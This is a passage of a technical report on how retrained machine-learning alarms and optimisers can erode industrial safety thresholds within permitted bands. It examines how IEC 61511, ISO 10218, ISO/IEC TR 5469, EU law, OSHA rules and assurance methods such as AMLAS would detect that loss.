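Suppose a vessel can safely hold 12 bar, and pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second if its outlet blocks. The sensor, logic and shut-off valve together take five seconds to respond, during which pressure rises by 1 bar, so the trip point can be no higher than 11 bar. Engineers might choose 10.5 bar to leave room for error. If an optimiser later raises throughput until a blockage adds 0.4 bar a second, and the trip point stays at 10.5 bar, pressure will reach 12.5 bar before the valve closes.

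*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) described the revised standard shortly before its publication. Several of the clauses it covers help to preserve effective sensitivity.

| Clause | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 5.2.6.1.9 and 7.2.5 | Analyse the impact of a modification |
| 5.2.6.1.10 | Assess functional safety periodically during operation |
| 11.8.4 and 11.8.5 | Set a maximum time for bypassing a safety function, and provide other protection meanwhile |
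| 16.2.2 | Monitor the quality of proof tests, and collect data on demands and reliability |
| 16.2.13 | Review the hazard analysis to confirm that its assumptions still hold |
| 16.3.1.4 | Carry out a proof test after a repair |
| 16.3.1.6 | Fully validate and proof-test the system after a change to its application program |
| 16.3.1.7 | Control and review any postponement of a proof test |

A review of the hazard analysis should reveal that pressure in the vessel now rises twice as fast. But Derbyshire points out that it is unclear how often, and at what point, plants should carry out this review. Management of change would catch the problem sooner if the plant treated higher throughput as a modification, but an increase within a permitted band might not trigger any review.

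### Comparing demands with the design

The demand rate determines how reliable a safety function must be. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for functions that rarely have to act:

required probability of failure on demand = tolerable rate of hazardous events / demand rate

When an alarm outside the safety system becomes less effective, the safety system has to act more often. IEC 61511 requires data to be collected on these demands, and that requirement is the part of the standard most likely to reveal the weakened alarm.

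In the earlier bearing example, when the alarm's miss rate rises from 1.2% to 11.6%, the trip acts about every 17 months instead of every 14 years. If the plant investigates whenever the trip acts at least twice in a five-year review period, it would notice the weaker alarm in about 86% of periods and investigate the original alarm needlessly in about 5%.

This check is useful but slow. With the weaker alarm, the second demand would come after nearly three years on average. Combining records from similar pumps would shorten the wait.

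### Independent layers

A layer of protection analysis is valid only if the layers are independent, so IEC 61511 limits how much protection a plant can attribute to its ordinary control system. Derbyshire explains that a protective layer in a control system that does not conform to the standard can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Clause 9.3.4 allows the plant to count only one such layer if a control-system fault starts the accident, and at most two otherwise. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report on the second edition, lists these limits among the main changes.

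A tenfold reduction means that the alarm and its operator together can fail at most one time in ten. Suppose the alarm misses 4.1% of dangerous bearings and the operator fails to act on 5% of correct alarms. Together they fail 8.9% of the time, so the plant can claim the full tenfold reduction. If the alarm misses 11.6%, the plant cannot claim it, even if the operator acts on every correct alarm. People reviewing the hazard analysis would discover this only if someone had estimated the miss rate.

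The standards also make it difficult to put a learned model inside the trip. IEC 61511 covers programs in restricted languages (clause 12.2.3), while anything written in a general-purpose language has to follow the software part of IEC 61508. ISO/IEC contrasts that part with learning-based development, and adds that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

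### Alarm management

Alarms have their own standard, ISA-18.2, which ISA issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Both treat alarm management as a continuing cycle. *The Importance of Auditing the Industrial Alarm Management System* (Viswanathan, 2014) lists the cycle's stages as an alarm philosophy, design and implementation, monitoring, management of change, assessment and audit.

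In rationalisation, a central task, a team decides whether each alarm is justified. According to exida's *I came across an interesting blog post the other day…*, the team documents the alarm's cause, consequence, corrective action, time to respond, priority and setpoint. For the solvent pump, the cause might be bearing wear and the consequence a seal leak. The setpoint might be 2.9 mm/s, with five days to respond by shutting down the pump and inspecting it.

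The approved entries form the master alarm database. *The importance and role of management of change* says that plants often lack one and instead keep the information scattered among spreadsheets, manuals and one employee's computer. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes differences in alarm settings between operators to missing management-of-change procedures.

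Stauffer, in *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, recommends that auditors compare the live settings with the approved values in the database, but says this cannot replace management of change. The comparison finds an unauthorised change only after someone has made it, and does not show whether the approved value was right.

The result also depends on whether the database lists a single value or a permitted band. If it lists 2.9 mm/s, an auditor will notice that an optimiser has raised the alarm to 4.5 mm/s, but if it lists a band of up to 5.6 mm/s, the alarm will pass. The recorded time to respond offers a better test of sensitivity, but using it would mean checking whether recent alarms came five days before failure, which a comparison of settings does not do.

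Alarms that adapt to conditions are harder to audit. Siemens notes that an alarm may stay on for more than a day because the right limit depends on the plant's operating state, and describes state-based alarming as an advanced technique. A team could approve limits of 2.9 mm/s for the pump at full speed and 2.2 mm/s at half speed, then list and check both. A limit that software recalculates every night has no fixed value to list. The database can hold the formula, but the formula will still match the approved version after a year of bearing wear has shifted the baseline. The plant would also need to record the calculated limit and compare it with the first one approved.

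### Drift allowances in nuclear plants

Engineers at nuclear plants calculate how far a measuring channel may drift between calibrations, and set the trip point far enough on the safe side of the limit to allow for that drift.

Suppose a safety analysis assumes that a trip acts before pressure reaches 100 bar. Engineers allow 1.5 bar for measurement error and 1.0 bar for drift. If the two are independent, they are unlikely to reach their extremes together, so engineers can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 1.8 bar, so they set the trip at 98.2 bar.

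At the next calibration, a technician records the pressure at which the trip acts, adjusts it and records the pressure again. If the first reading is 98.9 bar, the trip has drifted by 0.7 bar, which is within the allowance. If the first reading is 99.5 bar, it has drifted by 1.3 bar, which is more than the allowance. The trip would still have acted in time, but engineers now have evidence that their allowance was too small. If the technician recorded only the adjusted value, every entry would be 98.2 bar and engineers would have no record of the drift.

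A plant could use seeded faults to measure a learned alarm's miss rate before and after each retraining. The first measurement would show how much sensitivity the alarm had lost in service, and the second would show whether retraining had restored it.

### Checksums on robot settings

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. A new clause in Part 1, 5.3.5, covers the configuration of software safety parameters and includes checksums and identifiers as ways to verify them. A checksum is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code.

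If someone raises a robot's speed limit from 250 to 300 mm/s, the checksum will no longer match the approved one. On a small robot, this change could also raise the required reliability. The 2025 edition puts robots in Class I if the moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, the maximum force is no more than 50 N and the speed is no more than 250 mm/s. Safety functions on Class I robots need only integrity level 1, while those on faster, heavier or stronger robots need level 2.

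A checksum cannot detect changes in data that it does not cover. Suppose a checksum covers a robot's speed limit, while a separate machine-learning model scores the wear on its brakes and requests a repair when the score exceeds 0.7. After retraining, the model gives a worn brake 0.6, so nobody repairs it and the robot takes longer to stop. The checksum still matches because the speed limit has not changed. Including the model file in the checksum would reveal that someone had retrained the model, but not that the new version missed more worn brakes.

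### Three uses of AI and a standard in preparation

ISO/IEC's technical report of 2024, TR 5469, deals with AI more directly. It covers three uses:

1. **AI inside a safety function:** a model decides when to stop a press.
2. **A conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment:** fixed interlocks protect a distillation tower run by learning software, as at the ENEOS plant.
3. **AI in the development of a safety function:** software helps engineers to choose a trip point.

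A maintenance model for the solvent pump doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because it neither controls the pump nor forms part of its trip. The report's usage levels, including Level C, described earlier, suit it better.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Part of a safety-related system, with (A1) or without (A2) automated decisions | No |
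| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop such a system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the resulting function | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | Possible |

Under this scheme, a vibration alarm that influences the demand rate falls under Level C, so its baseline should not keep learning in service. The plant would have to freeze the baseline or show that the alarm belongs at Level D.

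The report also describes concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct output. In its example, software judges how close a person may safely stand to a machine, and then someone speeds up the machine. The sensor readings look the same, but the safe distance has changed. ISO/IEC recommends collecting performance data in operation and considering intervention if the safety assumptions no longer hold.

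These are good recommendations, but the certification company Nemko stresses that the report's guidance is not mandatory. The report's planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series.

ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024. Part 3 has reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Its scope lists essentially the same three uses as the 2024 report, so it may still cover a separate maintenance model only indirectly.

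### The six ways to lose sensitivity

The standards differ widely in how well they detect the six ways in which a threshold can lose sensitivity within the rules.

| What happens | IEC 61511 | Alarm standards | ISO 10218 checksums | TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit moves within its band | Yes, in a safety function | Yes, if the database lists a single value | Yes, for robot safety parameters | Not directly |
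| The model behind a fixed limit changes | Yes, in a safety function | No | No | Yes, if engineers verify the new model |
| The baseline absorbs the wear | Only through extra demands | Only if staff compare the limit with the original | No | Yes, by excluding learning in service below Level D |
| The process runs closer to the limit | Through extra demands or a review of the hazard analysis | Only if staff check the time to respond | No | Yes, where it causes concept drift |
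| The inspection interval grows | Yes for proof tests; otherwise through extra demands | No | No | Not directly |
| The response waits | Through limits on bypasses; otherwise through extra demands | Partly, through alarms that stay on | No | Not directly |

Nuclear calibration records would show a moved trip point or a drifting sensor, and would give engineers a reason to recalculate the drift allowance before lengthening a calibration interval. They would not show that a process had moved closer to its limit or that a planner had postponed a repair.

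The standards are weakest where a retrained model feeds an ordinary alarm. The alarm's limit still matches the database, and IEC 61511 does not cover the alarm because it has no safety function. TR 5469 addresses the problem but is voluntary. Unless the plant adopts it or tests the model for other reasons, the first sign of trouble may be an extra demand on the trip.

### Whether separation makes the drift harmless

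There is a strong argument that much of this drift is harmless if trips stay strictly separate from learning software. A trip with its own sensor, fixed limit and valve works just as well after someone retrains a maintenance model. The plant may stop more often, but the trip still prevents the accident.

The cap on control-system layers strengthens this argument. Suppose the tolerable rate is one pump fire in 1,000 years, six bearings a year become dangerous and operators never make mistakes. If engineers claim the maximum tenfold reduction for the alarm in the safety study, they assume 0.6 demands a year on the trip. If the alarm's miss rate later rises from 1.2% to 11.6%, the trip faces 0.7 demands a year, only slightly more than assumed. A trip designed to just meet the target would then allow one fire in about 860 years.

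The argument fails if the study takes its demand rate from the plant's past records. With the original alarm, those records would show about one demand in 14 years. Using that figure credits the alarm with an approximately 83-fold reduction in demands, far beyond the cap, without listing it as a protective layer. A trip that fails 1.4% of the time would then seem adequate, although it meets only integrity level 1. At the higher miss rate, fires would occur about once in 100 years on average, ten times the tolerable frequency, even if the trip passed every proof test.

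ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a similar case. A plant had not changed its safety system since installation and regularly proof-tested the devices. But a change in how equipment outside that system was operated and maintained had increased the demand rate, which raised the required integrity level to 3. The article's figures are unreliable because it writes one demand a year as 0.1, but the effect follows from Omron's formula.

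Electronic separation is therefore not enough to put a maintenance model at Level D. If bearing failures make the trip act more often, the model affects the safety function indirectly, even without an electronic connection. A plant can check for this by recalculating its risk without the model's benefit. If the result still meets the target, drift in the model does not threaten that target. Otherwise, the plant is relying on the model for safety and should measure its miss rate.

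Some thresholds have no later safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, to limit the harm from a missed defect. A camera that accepts a cracked brake part may be the last check before the part reaches a customer, and a pipe with a missed patch of corrosion can leak before any shutdown system acts.

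## What laws and regulators require

Laws bind a plant directly, but standards bind it only when a law, a contract or the plant's own rules adopt them. Product law mostly applies to a machine's supplier, and workplace law to the employer who uses it. A loss of sensitivity that begins after the sale may not be covered by either.

Suppose the owner of the solvent pump buys monitoring software and retrains its model every month on the plant's records. The software may set the alarm limit anywhere from 0.5 to 2.0 on the earlier fault-score scale. The failure database again leaves out worn bearings that fitters replaced in time, so the limit climbs from 1.27 to 1.80 over a year of retraining.

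The alarm now misses 11.6% of dangerous bearings instead of 4.1%. If six bearings a year become dangerous, it misses one about every 17 months instead of every four years. The miss rate rose by an average of only about 0.6 percentage points per retraining, and every limit stayed inside the permitted band.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Zoder (2026), in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*, reported efforts to postpone parts of it, including the requirements for outside assessment of machine-learning safety systems and for logging software versions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed neither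 requirement and kept the January date.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the rules on control systems. Some apply to every machine, and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

| Requirement | Machines covered |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and nobody may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard | All |
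| A log records interventions and uploaded versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | All |
| The machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving |
| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety-related decisions, which must be kept for one year | Self-evolving |
| People can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | Self-evolving |

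The first rule covers changes made by the machine or its operators, and it explicitly includes the learning phase. The annex counts people who adjust or maintain a machine as operators, so an engineer who retrains a model is probably one too.

This rule depends on whether a change could be dangerous, so a change within a permitted band can still break it. Suppose the manufacturer's risk assessment assumes that the alarm misses no more than 5% of dangerous bearings. In the example, this requires a limit of 1.36 or lower, so software that could raise the limit to 1.80 would break the rule.

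A very strict reading of the rule would forbid almost any increase in an alarm limit, because nearly every increase could let some hazard through. Manufacturers are more likely to read it as forbidding only increases beyond the limits in their risk assessment. The protection then depends on whether they wrote those limits as alarm settings or as the share of hazards the alarm may miss.

The manufacturer must also assess hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as a self-evolving machine changes in the ways intended. A supplier that sells software with a monthly retraining function could hardly argue that retraining was unforeseeable. Another clause requires machines to be designed so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and suppliers must provide any special equipment needed. For a learned alarm, that equipment could reasonably include recordings of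 worn bearings.

### What the logs would show

If the software in the pump example counts as safety software, the version log would show 12 uploads in a year. An inspector could see from the log when each model changed but not how many faults it missed. The wording requires a log of versions but does not clearly require keeping a working copy of each model. Without those copies, nobody could run the old and new models on the same faults.

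The logs exist only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section does not require anyone to review them routinely.

Five years can also be too short to show slow drift. If Alaska Airlines had recorded its maintenance intervals in such a log, the entry for December 1994 would have expired a month before flight 261 crashed, leaving only the two extensions of 1996. The limit on decision data is even shorter, at one year. In the pump example, the earliest decisions would be about to expire by the time the alarm limit reached 1.80.

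### When the regulation reaches the plant owner

These duties apply to the pump only if its monitoring software belongs to a control system or performs a safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Software sold to prevent seal fires could meet this definition. The same software sold to reduce downtime might not, even if the plant relied on it to prevent fires.

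A plant owner can take on a manufacturer's duties by making a substantial modification, which may be digital. As Zoder explains, anyone who makes such a change becomes the manufacturer, apart from non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. The change must meet three conditions:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
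3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Monthly retraining would probably fail two of this test's conditions. It fails the first because the supplier planned for it. Even if the owner had added retraining without the supplier's knowledge, it would fail the second, because the remedy would be to restore a lower alarm limit, not to add a guard or strengthen the pump. The retraining could therefore increase the risk of fire without making the owner a manufacturer.

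Article 45 provides a partial remedy. If a national authority finds that a machine meets the requirements but still presents a risk, it must require the responsible company in the supply chain to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. Transitional rules already extend this power to machines sold under the old directive. However, authorities can act only after they find out about the risk.

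### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and of such systems when they are built into a machine. A European Parliament summary describes the assessment as compulsory for both categories.

A handout from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association, describes three options for manufacturers. They can have a sample approved and then check their own production against it, have their full quality-assurance system assessed, or have each unit verified individually.

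The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Zoder, who represented Austria in the drafting of the old directive, cites recital 55 in the regulation's preamble to argue that a fully trained model falls outside these categories. Intertek (2025) argues that a model still counts even if its developers freeze it after training. It says the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Both have an interest in the answer, since Zoder now advises manufacturers and Intertek sells certification.

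The wording better supports the narrow reading. The regulation's list of safety components has one entry for software that performs safety functions and another for self-evolving components that use machine learning. If every learned model were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing. The rules on learning phases and intended evolution also suggest that the drafters had in mind machines that change after sale.

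Intertek's reading better fits the purpose of outside assessment. One reason to require such assessment is uncertainty about how to judge the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty also applies to a frozen neural network.

Official guidance has not settled the question. The German science news service idw reports that many specialists want the term clarified. The European Commission's guide to the regulation existed only as draft chapters, according to the compliance company IBF Solutions.

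The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) guides the organisations that assess machinery under the regulation. If a machine has a built-in learning system, these organisations assess only that system. The sheets do not define self-evolving behaviour.

Whether both readings cover monthly retraining depends on how it is done. If the software retrains itself and starts using the new model automatically, its behaviour evolves after sale and both readings should cover it. If an engineer retrains the model separately and uploads a frozen version each month, a supplier could argue on the narrow reading that no version is self-evolving, even though the alarm limit would rise from 1.27 to 1.80 just as it would with automatic retraining.

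Even an outside assessment might not reveal the change. Under the notified bodies' guidance, a type-examination certificate can last up to five years. A plant that retrains its model monthly would use 60 versions in that time. Approval of the first version is weak evidence about the last unless the assessor also examined the retraining procedure and set a limit on misses.

The European Commission's 2025 consultation draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition to its rules for manufacturing medicines, barred continuously learning models from critical uses. The final version may differ. Such a ban would stop an inspection model from adjusting itself between batches, but a manufacturer that replaced one frozen model with another would still need to compare their miss rates.

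### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. For products, an AI system is generally high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and the product needs third-party assessment. The act originally listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, where these requirements apply directly. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, so most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to it.

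The argument for the move was that it would avoid duplication. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that a safety component in a machine could have faced both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under each law. A single assessment could also be better for safety, because the same assessor would consider the model and the machine together.

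The drawback is that the Commission must still add the replacement requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules adopted under powers in the main law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for other high-risk products to that date, so the move creates no extra delay for machinery if the Commission meets its deadline.

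The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring after sale is the most relevant to the pump because it could oblige a supplier to track how its model performs in customers' plants. Its value would depend on what the supplier measured, since a supplier that tracked only alarm counts could mistake the higher limit for an improvement.

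These duties will cover only high-risk systems, so the dispute over frozen models also affects when they apply. On the narrow reading, a frozen safety model could be exempt from both outside assessment and the new AI requirements, unless the machine needs outside assessment for another reason.

The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control do not qualify. Under the preamble, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, which seems to let a supplier exclude a maintenance model by describing it as a way to increase output.

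However, another new paragraph overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. There is a good case that a camera making the final check for cracks in brake parts falls within the definition, though one that looks for scratched paint clearly does not.

The pump model is harder to classify, because its importance depends on whether the plant still replaces bearings on a fixed schedule. If the plant has dropped the schedule, the argument that a failure of the model endangers people is much stronger, even though the supplier would describe the product in the same way.

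### What employers must do

Workplace law applies to the plant owner whatever the supplier intended. The Machinery Regulation lets EU member states set rules to protect workers who use machines, and a 2009 EU directive requires employers to keep work equipment safe through adequate maintenance. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Both employer duties apply whether a person or a model decides when to repair equipment.

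General safety duties cover drift in an alarm's sensitivity but do not explain how to find it. An inspector could reasonably ask the owner how many worn bearings the alarm misses. The owner might answer with a list of approved limits, and the inspector would then judge whether that was enough, given what was reasonably practicable. Replaying a few dozen recordings of worn bearings after each retraining would cost little compared with a solvent fire, so there is a good case for inspectors to expect it.

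The United States has a more specific rule for plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued this process-safety rule in 1992, and it does not mention machine learning. It requires written management-of-change procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer must consider, among other things, its technical basis and its effect on safety and health.

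The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Fitting an identical bearing is a clear example. A retrained model is less clear, because the answer depends on how the plant wrote the specification:

| Design specification for the alarm | Is the model with a limit of 1.80 a replacement in kind? |
|---|---|
| The limit lies between 0.5 and 2.0 | Arguably yes, so the plant could skip the review |
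| The alarm misses no more than 5% of dangerous bearings | No, because it misses 11.6% |

Under the second specification, the plant also has to test each new model, because only testing can show whether the exemption applies. Under the first, an engineer can approve the model by reading its settings.

Even if management of change does not cover retraining, the same OSHA rule requires employers to inspect and test equipment such as pumps, sensors and alarms. They must do so as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice call for, and more often if operating experience shows a need. But a technician who tests the software with a score of 2.5 would hear the alarm and pass it whether the limit was 1.27 or 1.80. Only a test with realistic faults, including mild ones, would show the difference.

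The rule also requires a compliance audit at least every three years and an update of the hazard analysis at least every five. With monthly retraining, a plant could use 36 versions of the model between audits and 60 between updates. An auditor who examined only the current version would find that it complied with its band.

### Who has to notice

The duty to detect the higher miss rate depends on which law applies and how the supplier and the plant describe the model.

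| Law | Effect on monthly retraining within the band | Who must notice the loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, if the model performs a safety function | The design must prevent changes that could create a hazard | The manufacturer, mainly by anticipating it before sale |
| Machinery Regulation, if the model only advises on maintenance | Probably none | Nobody under this law, unless an authority investigates a risk |
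| AI requirements due by August 2028 | Depends on whether the system is high-risk | Probably the manufacturer, through monitoring after sale |
| EU and British workplace law | No specific rule on retraining | The employer |
| US process-safety rule | Needs review unless it is a replacement in kind | The employer |

For an ordinary maintenance model, responsibility falls mostly on the employer. This makes sense because the employer controls the pump, employs the fitters and can examine the bearings they remove. But the employer may not be able to inspect the model, and may not know that retraining has changed how it treats a worn bearing. The supplier understands the software but may never see the plant's repair records, so each could reasonably believe that the other is checking the model.

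None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate for such an alarm. An owner can set one in the design specification and require the supplier, by contract, to provide each retrained model for testing before use. Under the US rule, a model that exceeded the maximum would then need a management-of-change review, even if its alarm limit had stayed within the band.

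## Assurance methods and the evidence that they work

A maximum miss rate in a specification helps only if someone keeps checking that the alarm meets it. Engineers can organise this work with an assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows such a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence supporting those.

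For the solvent pump, the main claim might be that operators stop at least 90% of dangerously worn pumps before the seal leaks. Two narrower claims would support it: the alarm misses no more than 5% of worn bearings, and staff act in time on at least 95% of correct alarms. Together these give 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. The case would also state its assumptions, for example that the pump runs at the speeds used in the tests.

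Each piece of evidence should name the model version that engineers tested. After retraining, that evidence no longer describes the software in use, so the claim about misses is unsupported until engineers test again. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that changes to a learning component can invalidate a case that assessors have accepted.

A newer approach called Assurance 2.0 adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that engineers must answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for the pump might be that grit wore all the test bearings, while misalignment wears the plant's own bearings. Chen and colleagues tried their version on the development of a self-driving vehicle. They note that building and maintaining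 these cases by hand takes a lot of time, and that inconsistencies appear when the system changes quickly.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS so that engineers build the safety case alongside the model.

| Stage | What it could mean for the pump alarm |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide how much of the fire risk the model must control, given the trip and the fitters |
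| 2. Safety requirements | Turn "warn before the seal leaks" into a measurable target, such as catching 95% of worn bearings five days before failure |
| 3. Data management | Collect separate recordings for training, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model, log the design choices and test it internally |
| 5. Model verification | Have independent staff test it on recordings that the developers have never seen |
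| 6. Model deployment | Connect it to the sensors and work orders, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions |

The fifth stage prevents developers from tuning a model to the faults in the test. The more critical the model, the more independent the testers should be, up to a separate team or organisation. The sixth stage applies to the first installation and every later update. Retraining produces a new model, so a plant would also need to repeat the verification.

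AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Chen and colleagues argue that it does not fully address learning during operation, and that engineers have few tools to automate AMLAS.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian-detection component for automatic emergency braking, and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. This shows that a team can use the method on a realistic component. To learn whether AMLAS reduces missed hazards, researchers would have to compare similar systems built with and without it.

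### A version for reinforcement learning

A controller that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of labelled examples, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three datasets of AMLAS with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

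| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of trials | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. These failures are a good argument for testing difficult cases separately, because random trials contain too few of them to change the average.

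The verdicts are more certain than the results justify. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so the developers had not shown that the vehicle met the first requirement. An average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that every trip stayed within 20.

### Updating the case from operating data

In a dynamic assurance case, engineers use operating data to keep checking its claims. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes continuously re-estimating the main reliability figures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) combines test results with evidence from operation and warns that engineers can overestimate safety if they ignore use outside the tested conditions.

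That warning matters for the pump. Suppose tests show that the alarm misses 4% of worn bearings at normal speeds, but the plant runs the pump faster than this 10% of the time. If engineers don't know how the alarm performs at the higher speed, the cautious assumption is that it misses every worn bearing there. The claimed miss rate then rises from 4% to 13.6%. To keep the rate below 5%, the plant could run the pump outside the tested range only about 1% of the time.

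Pump speed is easy to measure every day, while missed faults are rare and may go unrecorded. A dynamic case can therefore reveal a broken assumption long before there is enough data to re-estimate the miss rate.

### A limit that the optimiser cannot change

The first practical control is a limit based on the hazard, stored where the optimiser has no write access. Suppose seals fail when vibration reaches 6 mm/s, vibration from a worn bearing rises by at most 0.5 mm/s a day, and the plant needs three days to obtain a spare and stop safely. The limit must then be no higher than 6 − (3 × 0.5) = 4.5 mm/s. The calculation does not include the false alarm rate, so frequent false alarms cannot raise the limit.

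The limit should apply to the measured vibration, not to the model's score, because retraining can change the score. Engineers also have to recalculate the limit when operating conditions change. For example, if the plant drives the pump harder and vibration rises by 1 mm/s a day, the limit falls to 3.0 mm/s.

The optimiser can still set an earlier warning below the hazard-based limit. *Process-Aware Cross-Layer Adaptation for O-RAN-Enabled Industrial Systems* (Delavari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for factory inspection that follows a similar order. It rejects any combination of settings that breaks a safety constraint and then compares the rest for efficiency. Production and safety controllers must approve changes to the conveyor speed.

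### Caps on each step and on the total

The second control limits how far the miss rate may rise in one update and in total. In the earlier example of monthly retraining, the miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each update, so a cap of one point per update would have allowed the entire increase. A cap of one point above the first approved version's miss rate would have stopped the increase within three updates.

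*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) provides the best evidence for the cumulative cap. It simulates a company that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic model. An update is acceptable if it improves either sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) without lowering the other by more than five points.

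In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after ten updates both would be 6.25 points lower. A rule that compared each version only with the last approved one repeatedly allowed this decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". Rules that compared each version with all earlier approved ones kept the decline under control.

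Comparing only with the original version also has a weakness, because a model can lose most of its improvement and still be acceptable. This rule therefore had the worst results in a second simulation, where the models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The rule that used only the last version had the best average performance in that simulation, so stricter checks can reduce average performance.

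The strictest rules also limit the build-up of errors over repeated tests. Suppose a plant tests a harmful update every month, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If the tests are independent, at least one harmful update will get through in about 46% of years.

The simulations involved medical software. The formal guarantees assume that conditions stay the same, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees fail when the data change over time. In a plant with ageing machines, the caps are still sensible, but their exact error rates may not hold.

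### A fixed reference set

After each retraining, the plant should run the new model on the same recordings of worn and healthy bearings. The test should cover the signal processing and the alarm limit as well as the model. If the software uses a rolling baseline, each recording must also include the weeks before the fault, or the test will not show whether the baseline adjusts to the wear and masks it.

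Testing the old and new models on the same faults makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the new model misses five faults that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. If the two models were equally good, a result this one-sided against the new one would occur only about one time in 32. The plant would have good reason to reject the update even if the overall miss rate had risen by only two or three percentage points.

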